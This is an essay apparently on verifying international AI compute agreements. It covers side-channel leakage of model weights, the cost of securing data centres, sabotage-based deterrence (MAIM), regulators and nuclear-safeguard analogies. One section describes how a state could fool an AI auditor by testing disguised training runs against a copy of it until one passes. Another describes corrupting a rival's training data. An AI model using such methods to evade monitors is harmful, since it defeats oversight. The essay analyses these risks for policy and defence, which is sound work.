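*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how much hidden communication a verifier could tolerate if the data centre's owner were the attacker. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence. If shielding, jamming and inspections held secret leaks to 5,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would take more than three years. The two-terabyte model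 from the earlier example would take about a century. Short secrets, such as the description of a software flaw, would still get out within seconds. The researcher estimates that materials for the defences would cost less than 1% of the price of the chips they guard. These results come from a three-week survey, and nobody has built the system.

Imperfect detection also works much better against long violations than against short ones. Suppose that inspectors have a 5% chance of catching a cheat on any given day. A thief who needs one day gets away with it 95% of the time. The invented training run in the earlier example takes about 116 days, and the chance of escaping detection throughout is

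0.95¹¹⁶ ≈ 0.003,

or about one in 400. The sum assumes that each day brings a fresh chance of discovery. If the operator has found a blind spot in the monitoring, the inspectors may miss the training run on all 116 days for the same reason.

Weak barriers can discourage cheating only while a party cares about being caught. A government that believes its rival is about to pull far ahead may decide that it no longer needs the agreement. Interests can also shift slowly. China has more reason to stay in while it needs foreign chips than it will have once it can make its own, and the United States may see little reason to sign while it is ahead. The other parties therefore need enough warning to respond when one stops caring about being caught.

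### The auditor's own computers

The argument that computers cannot be secured also applies to the verifier's computers, which is a difficulty for plans that rely on an AI system to inspect the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves suggest an AI that would read code and commands on site and report only whether the operator complies, though they call the idea speculative.

Such an auditor would have a very difficult job because its opponent is a state. That state will have read the auditor's code and perhaps its weights, because no state would admit an inspector whose workings it had not examined. It also prepares the data that the auditor sees. It can keep a copy of the auditor and test disguised training runs on it until one passes, without the verifier ever learning about the failed attempts. Machine-learning researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate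 changes to an input can make a model misjudge it badly.

The objection is weaker against simple auditors. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a draft design by Naci Cankaya in which each side uses only computers that it trusts. The verifier picks outputs from the data centre to check, both sides' machines repeat the calculation inside a sealed room, and the operator inspects the short verdict before it leaves. Data passes between the two sides' machines as light, so there is no electrical connection between them. The verdict depends on whether the fingerprint of the repeated calculation matches the original, so clever wording cannot change it. It is harder to establish whether a matching calculation was also allowed. If an AI model has to judge that, the operator can again try to fool it. The essay also reports Cankaya's warning that many parts of the proposal need extensive work.

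Cryptography may offer another solution. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing the data. Some checks hardly depend on computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, although a count does not show what the chips are doing.

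### Deterrence that needs weak defences

Some strategists would prefer rival AI projects to stay vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't, so other states have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

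Rival governments could begin by spying, then bribe an insider to corrupt the training data or have hackers quietly degrade the model. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame an ordinary bug. If that failed, rivals could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. A government that expects this has little reason to risk racing for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

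The threat to attack data centres works only if the attacks would succeed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further, saying that if a state hardened its AI project while dismissing demands for openness and talks, they would take that as ample confirmation of hostile intent.

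Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not pursue RAND's fifth security level. Weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing, and if they can stop it by hacking, they don't need to use missiles. But a containment rule requires the fifth level, so the same data centre can't suit both MAIM and containment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to settle between the two, with security that stops terrorists but not superpowers.

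A middle ground of this kind is hard to maintain, because the patches that keep out criminals also keep out spies, and no government could convincingly call a rival's purchase of better computers an act of aggression. Hacking agents like those that broke into Hugging Face also give small groups some of the labour that only states used to have. As terrorists become more capable, the security needed to stop them gets closer to what is needed to stop a state.

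A data centre can be secure against theft and still be vulnerable to attack. Strong encryption and one-way links protect the weights, but they don't stop a missile or a cut power line. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project without being able to steal from it. Treaty supporters also want data centres to remain somewhat vulnerable. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures against a state that breaks a treaty. The drawback, which worries Delaney, is that if hacking no longer works, the remaining ways to stop a project are more violent.

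Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as temporary. They hope it will hold off a reckless race for some years, until states can move to verified agreements, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards accepting inspections. On this view a state could harden its sites later, once inspectors are inside. That order exposes the state's secrets to the inspectors, but hardening first makes the state look as if it is preparing to race. The two sides would probably have to admit inspectors and harden their sites in small matching steps.

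Critics doubt that sabotage would work well enough to be worth protecting. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that attacks would mostly cause delay, since developers can resume from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also argues that the reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when a rival has crossed the line that would justify it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more.

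Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Delaney, questions the comparison with nuclear weapons, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it makes no difference whether the victim can identify the saboteur. In his later review, Delaney multiplies three rough guesses. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

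0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

If he is roughly right, states that left their data centres poorly secured for the sake of MAIM would give up containment for something that probably won't happen.

Both camps need verification. Delaney thinks a standoff could last only if each side could confirm that the other was holding back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls treaties without verification toothless. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on checking every party's compliance.

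### Regulators who answer to the state

Several treaty plans leave much of the daily enforcement to national regulators. In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes regulators independent enough from politics to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Such regulation would be hard to achieve in China, where regulators work under the Communist Party and enforcement of AI rules tends to happen in selective campaigns.

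Local governments may also obstruct inspections. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that has won a giant data centre would have similar reasons to delay an inspector's entry, since the centre brings jobs and prestige.

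China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic model. The two bodies that oversee it sit inside Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also carries out its own inspections. A compute agreement could likewise require competent regulators and access for outside inspectors, without requiring the regulators to be independent.

A national regulator's independence matters less than these plans imply, in any country. A national regulator can catch a company that is deceiving its own government, and China's central government may be good at that when it wants to be. But no regulator, Chinese or American, is likely to expose a violation that its own head of state has ordered. The rival state or an international body has to do that, as in Cankaya's design.

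### Agreements that survive a breach

The fragility argument is right about some agreements and wrong about others, depending on how much harm one undetected breach can do.

| Rule | Result of one undetected breach | Can it rest on imperfect security? |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model must stay inside secured sites | Containment of that model ends permanently | No |
| Operators may run only permitted models at scale | A forbidden model runs somewhere, probably on few chips at first | Partly, if small-scale use does limited harm |
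| No model may exceed a cap on training size | Some computing goes uncounted | Yes, if no model past the cap exists to steal |

Containment is demanding because small risks add up. Suppose that ten sites hold the model and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance that at least one site leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. States might still want a containment rule to delay a leak, but they should plan for one to happen eventually.

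Flaws shared across sites are most dangerous to rules that can tolerate a few breaches. A cap on training still works if one site in fifty deceives its monitors. But if all fifty use the same monitoring device and the operator finds a way to fool it, the whole country's computing could go uncounted at once. A verifier can guard against this by using several kinds of check that don't share parts or software.

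Harack and colleagues give some reason for optimism about these more forgiving rules. They made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with existing hardware.

The cap in the table avoids the containment problem if states agree on it before anyone has trained past it, because a thief can then steal only models that the agreement allows. If they agree later, the forbidden weights already exist, and a thief can steal them instead of doing the training run. A late cap therefore still requires containment, unless the owners delete those models and can prove that they kept no copies.

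## The cost of securing compute and the cost of a breach

Security costs money and slows down the people who work at a site, and each extra measure usually removes less risk than the one before. A government that wants a secure data centre therefore has to decide how much security is enough. Economists look for the level that minimises the sum of what the owner spends on security and the loss it should still expect from breaches.

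### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard version of this calculation comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It uses three quantities:

- v is the probability of a breach if the owner adds nothing to its existing precautions.
- L is the loss, in money, if a breach happens.
- z is the extra spending on security.

Gordon and Loeb also allow for the chance that nobody attacks, but the owner of a frontier model should assume that somebody will. If S(z) is the probability of a breach after spending z, the owner wants to minimise

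z + S(z) × L.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the risk, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. Their example of complete safety is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which would also be unusable. The owner should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

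The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S(z). Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves and found that, for both, this amount is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected with no extra spending (v × L). Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where they developed the model, still offers 37% as a practical benchmark for company budgets.

In one of the two families, extremely exposed information may deserve little or no security spending, because spending hardly lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a division, which may be hopeless to guard because so many people know about it. A busy frontier training site might be in a similar position.

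### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A site holds a dangerous model, and the yearly chance of a breach is 20%. Spending z billion dollars reduces it to 0.2 ÷ (1 + z), so the first billion halves the risk and the second takes it from 10% to 6.7%. A breach would cost society $100 billion. The total to minimise, in billions of dollars, is

z + 100 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + z) = z + 20 ÷ (1 + z).

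At the minimum, the slope is zero:

1 − 20 ÷ (1 + z)² = 0, so z = √20 − 1 ≈ 3.47.

| Spending ($ billion) | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 3.47 | 4.47% | 4.47 | 7.94 |
| 9 | 2% | 2 | 11 |
| 19 | 1% | 1 | 20 |

The best choice is to spend about $3.5 billion, or 17% of the original expected loss, and accept a 4.5% chance of a breach. Enough isolation to get the chance down to 1% would cost so much that society would be no better off than with no extra security. States that spend sensibly will therefore still suffer some breaches, and their agreement has to allow for them.

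Now suppose that the site's owner would bear only $5 billion of the loss, mostly in lost trade secrets and customers. Its own expected cost is z + 1 ÷ (1 + z). The first dollar spent on security reduces its expected loss by one dollar, and each later dollar reduces it by less, so the owner spends nothing and the chance of a breach stays at 20%. This is a rational choice for the owner because other people would bear the remaining $95 billion.

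Economists call such a loss an externality. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the Gordon-Loeb model, describes an extension that counts outsiders' losses as well as the owner's when calculating how much to spend. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and written by people who worked on RAND's security levels, applies the same reasoning to AI companies. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Competition further discourages spending on security, because a company that invests heavily in it may fall behind rivals that do not.

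Countries have the same problem. If terrorists steal a model from a data centre in one country and use it in another, the host country suffers only part of the damage. A shared security standard in a compute agreement would help with both the externality and the competition, since every member would bear the cost of security at the same time.

### Losses that are hard to price

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their economic model for catastrophes. They assumed a loss small enough that the owner cares only about the average loss, and they explicitly excluded the protection of national assets. They therefore excluded cases like a dangerous AI model held at a secured site.

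If the breach in the example cost $10 trillion, a hundred times more, the best spending would rise to about $44 billion and the chance of a breach would fall to 0.45%. Spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so a planner who underestimates the loss by a factor of four would spend about half as much as they should. That is reassuring if the loss is merely uncertain, but not if it could include millions of deaths, which have no agreed dollar value. Governments also have good reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average.

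The 37% limit is also less reliable than its use as a benchmark suggests. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have extended it to many other curves, but it fails for some. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises the figure to nearly 100%. His curves describe threats that enough money can remove almost entirely. If a $19 billion programme would end the risk in the example, and a partial programme would reduce it proportionally, society should spend the full $19 billion to avoid an expected loss of $20 billion.

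Some security spending probably works like this. An air gap with one forgotten cable protects much less than a complete one, so the last part of the work may bring most of the benefit. Gordon and Loeb assumed that owners could buy security in small steps with no fixed costs, which doesn't fit a shielded building or a new chip.

Their model also covers only a single period, so it leaves out lasting losses. A government that spends too much this year can cut the budget next year, but if it spends too little, it may lose the weights for good. This is a reason to start with more security than the formula implies and relax it later if experience allows.

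When nobody can agree on L, governments can instead choose an acceptable probability of a breach and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Nuclear regulators do something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Any such target still implies a value for L. In the invented example, paying to reach a 1% chance of a breach makes sense only if a breach would cost at least $2 trillion. But diplomats can probably agree on a probability more easily than on L.

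States can also reduce the loss from a breach, which the model treats as fixed. They can keep fewer copies of a dangerous AI model, delete it, or agree never to train it. If a site is so exposed that spending more on security would help little, reducing the loss may be the only option worth paying for.

### Risk across many sites

The example covers one site for one year, whereas an agreement would cover many sites for many years. Suppose that 50 sites each have a 2% chance of a breach per year, independently of one another. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach is

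1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4%,

and the average number of breaches is five. To keep the chance of any breach over the five years down to 10%, each site would need a yearly risk of about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. Nobody could confirm from experience that a site was that safe, because the 50 sites together would build up only 250 years of operation in five years.

This calculation assumes that breaches at different sites are independent. If all 50 sites use the same equipment and a flaw in that equipment is the only way in, the chance of any breach over five years falls to about 10%, but a breach may then affect every site. This is an improvement for a containment rule, since losing one copy of a model does nearly as much damage as losing fifty, but not for a cap on training, which fails if more than a few sites are compromised.

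Having fewer sites reduces the risk in two ways. There are fewer places to attack, and the same budget buys more security at each. Take the same 2% yearly risk, suppose that it falls to 2% ÷ (1 + z) after spending z billion dollars at a site, and give the whole network $50 billion:

| Sites | Spending per site | Yearly risk per site | Chance of any breach in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 billion | 1% | 92% |
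| 5 | $10 billion | 0.18% | 4.4% |

The comparison makes large sites look better than they are. A data centre ten times the size has more staff, deliveries and equipment to protect, so the same spending would protect it less well. It is also a more attractive target. The Foundation for American Innovation describes frontier data centres as already holding an "unprecedented concentration of value", and merging them would concentrate it further.

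A large site is also a single point of failure. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at the data centres running AI for the US government could put vital national functions at risk. One fire, power cut or missile does far more harm if a country has five sites than if it has fifty. Governments that fear sabotage will therefore want to spread their chips across more sites than governments that fear theft, which is easier to prevent when chips are kept together.

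The two aims conflict less if only the dangerous models are concentrated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, proposes placing every system with direct access to protected weights in a "weight enclave". Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. The rest of the network can span several sites. But the draft warns that training one model across several facilities may be infeasible under these rules, so a company might need one very large enclave for training.

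An agreement could follow the same pattern, keeping dangerous models in a few expensive, secured sites and the remaining chips in ordinary data centres under a cap. A thief who wants a model held at several secured sites will choose the weakest, so those sites should have roughly equal defences.

### What top-level security costs

The IFP essay estimates that full-scale facilities at the highest level would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. This figure covers the construction of whole facilities and does not separate out the cost of security. The essay recommends starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The pilots would run finished models but not do large-scale training. In an emergency, they could also securely hold a model that a company discovered was dangerous after training it.

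Time may be harder to find than money. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do that, the companies must prepare buildings, chips and staff years in advance. Chip makers, for example, need years to develop new hardware protections. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the group behind the standard, projects that on the present path this level of security will arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research.

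The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost the owner of an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. That is about $10 million for each week of delay. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a one-year wait for a shielded building would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site more than $5 billion.

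The loss of research speed is the least certain drawback of securing compute. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in a talk that the strict separation of teams usual in secret government work would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). She also thought US security clearances were too slow for the industry, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

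*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes how researchers would work under tight security. They would wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They could export little data, in case it revealed the weights, and they would hear less about other teams' results. The author expects safety research to suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the newest model in many ways, which requires broad access. The author still considers this a minimal sacrifice for anyone building technology that might cause extreme harm.

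Neither Thiergart nor the Apollo researcher gives a percentage for the slowdown. Under an agreement, part of the slowdown might not be a loss. A company that adopts strict security alone falls behind its rivals, but if the rivals have to adopt it too, their relative positions change much less. Some states would also sign because they wanted AI development to go more slowly. Slower safety research would still be a loss to them, since they would be hoping to use the extra time for it.

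### The price of verification equipment

Equipment that checks what the chips are doing should be much cheaper than a fortified data centre. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya sets a target of fitting it to existing data centres for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the system and measured its cost. Cankaya chose this target because he expects governments and companies to reject anything much more expensive, although he thinks it would be sensible to pay huge sums to prevent a catastrophe.

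If each chip at the 30,000-chip site in the earlier example costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and cables, the hardware is worth $1.2 billion. The monitors could then cost $12 million at 1% or $120 million at 10%. If the site draws about 50 megawatts, the Carnegie estimate implies that each week of delay costs around $5 million. Shutting the site for two months to install the monitors would cost more than three times as much as the monitors under the 1% target. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. It would help greatly if the chips could keep running during installation.

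Even a small percentage of the whole industry's spending on hardware is a large sum. The consultancy McKinsey forecast $5.2 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by 2030. About 15% would go on land, materials and site work and 25% on energy, which leaves about $3.1 trillion, mostly for chips and other computing hardware. One per cent of that is $31 billion, and 10% is $310 billion. The actual cost would be lower, because an agreement would exempt small clusters and some countries would not join. Monitoring most of the world's AI chips might cost about as much as IFP's top-security facilities at 1%, but at 10% it would be one of the most expensive arms control measures ever attempted.

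### Four kinds of loss

So far L has stood for a single loss, but a compute agreement can fail in several ways that hurt different people.

| Loss | Who bears most of it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals weights | The public, if the thief misuses the model | No |
| A violation goes undetected | The states that kept their word | Often, if they find out before the cheat reaches its goal |
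| Secrets leak to the verifier | The operator | No |
| The agreement collapses | All its members | Perhaps, through new talks |

The owner of stolen model weights loses expensive intellectual property, but Thiergart considers it much worse that the thief can remove the model's safety training and use the model for anything. An undetected violation of an agreement does more damage the closer the violator gets to the forbidden capability.

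Secrets that could leak to the verifier may be harder to protect than weights because, as Thiergart points out, an important advance in training methods can fit into a few lines of code. A rival that knows the methods can speed up its own research and plan better sabotage. The verifier gains some of what the operator loses, so the two countries together may lose less than the operator does. The operator may still refuse to sign because of its own loss.

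Cankaya also warns that, even if nobody cheated, an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. He expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At that volume, software that wrongly flagged just one workload in a million would raise at least one false alarm a day on average.

With several losses, the total to minimise becomes

z + p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄,

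where each p is the probability of one kind of failure and each L is its cost. The failures overlap, since a verifier caught stealing secrets could bring down the whole agreement, so planners have to avoid counting the same damage twice. A single measure can also lower one probability and raise another. More sensitive monitors catch more violations but cause more false alarms, and any monitor gives spies another possible way in.

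Suppose, using invented figures, a set of monitors costs $0.1 billion. The monitors reduce the chance of an undetected violation, which would cost the verifier $100 billion, from 20% to 5%. They also raise the chance of a leak of secrets, which would cost the operator $50 billion, from 1% to 3%. The verifier's expected loss falls by $15 billion and the operator's rises by $1 billion. An operator that considered only its own site would refuse the monitors. If both countries install them, however, each gains $15 billion as verifier, loses $1 billion as operator and pays $0.1 billion for equipment, so each is almost $14 billion better off. This example illustrates why reciprocal inspection is much easier to accept than one-sided inspection, and why a country with few chips to inspect has less to offer in return.

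### Who should pay

Governments could make companies liable for the damage from a breach. In the first invented example, a company that had to pay the full $100 billion would choose the best level of security without being told to. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If it could pay at most $30 billion, it would spend about $1.4 billion on security and leave an 8% chance of a breach. Victims would also have to prove which breach had harmed them, and many breaches stay secret.

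A subsidy avoids these problems. The owner in the example bears 5% of the loss. If the government pays 95% of the security bill, the owner also bears 5% of the cost, so it chooses $3.5 billion of security and pays about $170 million of that itself. However, companies may label ordinary construction as security, so the government needs a clear standard for what counts. IAPS recommends an official standard for AI data centres, partly so that companies can prove their security to insurers and investors. It also wants public money for defensive technologies that the market underfunds.

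Governments have cheaper incentives too. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure sites with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. American states could also attach conditions to tax breaks they already give. Epoch AI's *AI Datacenter Cost Breakdown* assumes no sales tax on data centre equipment, because most states exempt it. A typical sales tax of around 6% would be several times Cankaya's 1% target. If a state made its exemption depend on installing monitors, most operators would therefore save much more in tax than they spent on monitors.

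The IFP essay proposes that the government own the most secure sites, with companies helping to run them as they do America's national laboratories. Public ownership deals with the externality because the government is responsible for far more of the harm than a company would be. A serious drawback under a treaty is that the state the verifier is supposed to watch would directly control the most dangerous models, so publicly owned sites would probably need stricter inspection than private ones.

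Who pays for verification is a separate question, because an inspector who depends on the operator for money is easy to pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency funds its inspections mainly from contributions by all its members, with richer countries paying more. A compute agreement could copy this, or the United States and China could each pay for the monitors it installs in the other's data centres. In Cankaya's design, neither side trusts chips made by the other, so each would have to build some of the equipment itself anyway.

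## What verification has to achieve

Some breaches will happen however much states spend on security, so a compute agreement needs a standard that doesn't require perfect isolation but still makes the agreement worth signing. Nuclear diplomats agreed on such a standard more than fifty years ago. The model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines their purpose as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. This standard doesn't require inspectors to account for every gram or make theft impossible.

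An AI version would require the verifier to detect any violation big enough to matter, early enough for other states to respond, with few false alarms and without learning the operator's secrets. People designing AI verification propose similar standards. Cankaya accepts undetected evasion if it is too small to have consequences, and adds that the monitoring must not make the site easier to break into. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage.

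### Quantities and deadlines

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turned the general purpose of safeguards into numbers in 1977. The group proposed provisional guidelines for the amount of nuclear material considered significant, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. These guidelines have shaped inspections ever since.

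The amount that matters, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The table takes quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and detection targets from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
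| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran thinks these numbers are too lenient and would cut the quantities in the top row by a factor of about eight. He also points out that the one-month target is longer than it takes to make the bomb parts but far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could hardly finish their report in that time. The agency also doesn't always meet its own targets. In 2000, it fully met the deadlines at 85% of the facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

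For a cap on training, the equivalent of a significant quantity is the computing needed to train a forbidden model, such as the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. For a containment rule, it is a single copy of the weights. An inspector can detect the theft of eight kilograms of plutonium by weighing what remains in the store, but copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so stocktaking cannot reveal the theft.

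Chips can't be copied, so inspectors can keep accounts of computing much as they do of uranium. But such accounts are never exact. Cochran estimates that plants which extract plutonium from used fuel can't account for 0.5–1% of what passes through them, and that a large plant could lose enough for a bomb in about a month without anyone noticing. If a country declared a million chips and the verifier's figures were off by 1%, the work of 10,000 chips could go undetected, which would be enough to finish the hypothetical training run in just under a year.

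### Seals, gates and swabs

IAEA inspectors can't stay at every site, so they leave seals behind. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can get in without breaking the seal or the container. Some seals are loops of wire or fibre with unique markings, and others have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Seals don't stop anyone from getting in, and a broken one isn't proof of theft, because accidents and emergencies break seals too. When a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

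If inspectors found a broken seal on a rack of chips, they could count the chips to check whether any were missing. But if the rack also held a dangerous model, they could not determine by any measurement whether somebody had copied it.

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles. To check that a Soviet factory at Votkinsk had stopped making them, American inspectors watched its gates for two decades and could X-ray any container large enough to hold one. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors watched an American plant in Utah. Neither side had to see the production line, because a missile is useless until it leaves the factory and is too big to smuggle out. A gate check at a data centre might catch someone removing racks of chips. It would be much less likely to catch someone carrying out a drive in a pocket, and it would not detect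 a forbidden model running inside the building.

Uranium enrichment plants are a closer match, because their owners have industrial secrets to protect. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules meant to let them check whether anyone is enriching uranium too far without learning how the centrifuges work. Since the mid-1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and analysed the particles, which can reveal enrichment that ended long before the visit. A chip holds no such trace of past work once new data has overwritten its memory, so the verifier needs a record made while the work was running.

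### Who decides what is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that both numbers were political rather than expert judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying the inspections would allow. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

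American opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could muffle a test by setting it off inside a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on guesses about geology and construction, and opponents chose the guesses that made cheating look easier. Daley expects opponents of any AI agreement to use the same tactic, since somebody can always describe another way to evade it. He wants the two sides to test monitoring methods jointly before their positions harden. As a precedent, scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the later test-ban treaty, though AI negotiators won't have that long.

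Negotiators of an AI agreement would also start from a worse position. A seismograph in Norway can record a Russian explosion without anyone's permission, but no instrument outside a data centre can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The verifier therefore depends far more on access, which exposes more secrets. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and doubters in the inspecting state then demand more access than before. Better analysis can add to the fear of spying, because a rival's AI might work out a laboratory's research schedule from records that looked harmless when the operator handed them over.

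### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges and stored uranium to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. This interval is called the breakout time. The United States left the deal in 2018, but the method has remained in use. Negotiators decide how long other states need to notice a violation, confirm it and respond, then choose limits that make the breakout time longer than that.

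For a cap on training, breakout time is roughly

(operations the forbidden model needs − operations already done legally) ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

The 30,000 chips in the earlier example took 116 days because they started from nothing. Now suppose that the operator has legally trained a model right up to the cap of 10²⁶ operations and can simply carry on. It needs only another 2 × 10²⁵ operations:

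2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days.

A cap set just below the danger level is close to useless, because a party with 100,000 chips could get from the cap to the danger level in less than six days, leaving the verifier no time to act. To guarantee the verifier a full year, the cap would have to be about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations below the danger level, which is more than ten times what the hypothetical model needs in total. States would have to either set a much lower cap and accept weaker models, or limit how many chips one party can bring together, as the Iran deal limited centrifuges.

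The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal could also rely on physics staying the same. In AI, if better methods halve the computing that a forbidden model needs, a cheat starting from scratch could build it in half the time, and one starting from a legal model may need no more computing at all. The limits would need regular revision, preferably under a procedure agreed in advance, because every revision reopens the argument about what is enough.

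Copying weakens the comparison with nuclear programmes even more. Iran could not duplicate another country's bomb material, however many centrifuges it had, but a state that steals a model's weights has the model without training it, so the calculation does not apply. Daley writes that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

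Daley considers a milder bargain in which each side may carry out large training runs but must declare them in advance and let the other monitor them. This would give each side time to react. He thinks it suits states that expect the race to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A state that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have no reason to warn its rival.

### The cheat who fears being caught

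Cankaya takes the idea of a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. They wanted more efficient protections than those needed against an attacker who doesn't care about being detected and can try again after every failure. Because a covert adversary is exposed the first time it fails, the defender doesn't have to block every attack.

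Cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating would gain a state $10 billion and that getting caught would cost it $300 billion in sanctions, lost trade and a rival freed from its own limits. A 5% chance of detection is then enough to deter it, because the expected penalty is $15 billion. But the state also has to believe that others would act on the evidence. If it thinks they would do so only half the time, the expected penalty falls to $7.5 billion, which is less than the gain from cheating.

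Even certain detection will not deter a state that values the gain from a violation above the penalty. Other states can then only try to stop the violation before it succeeds. This requires early detection, whereas a penalty would still harm the violator if imposed a year late.

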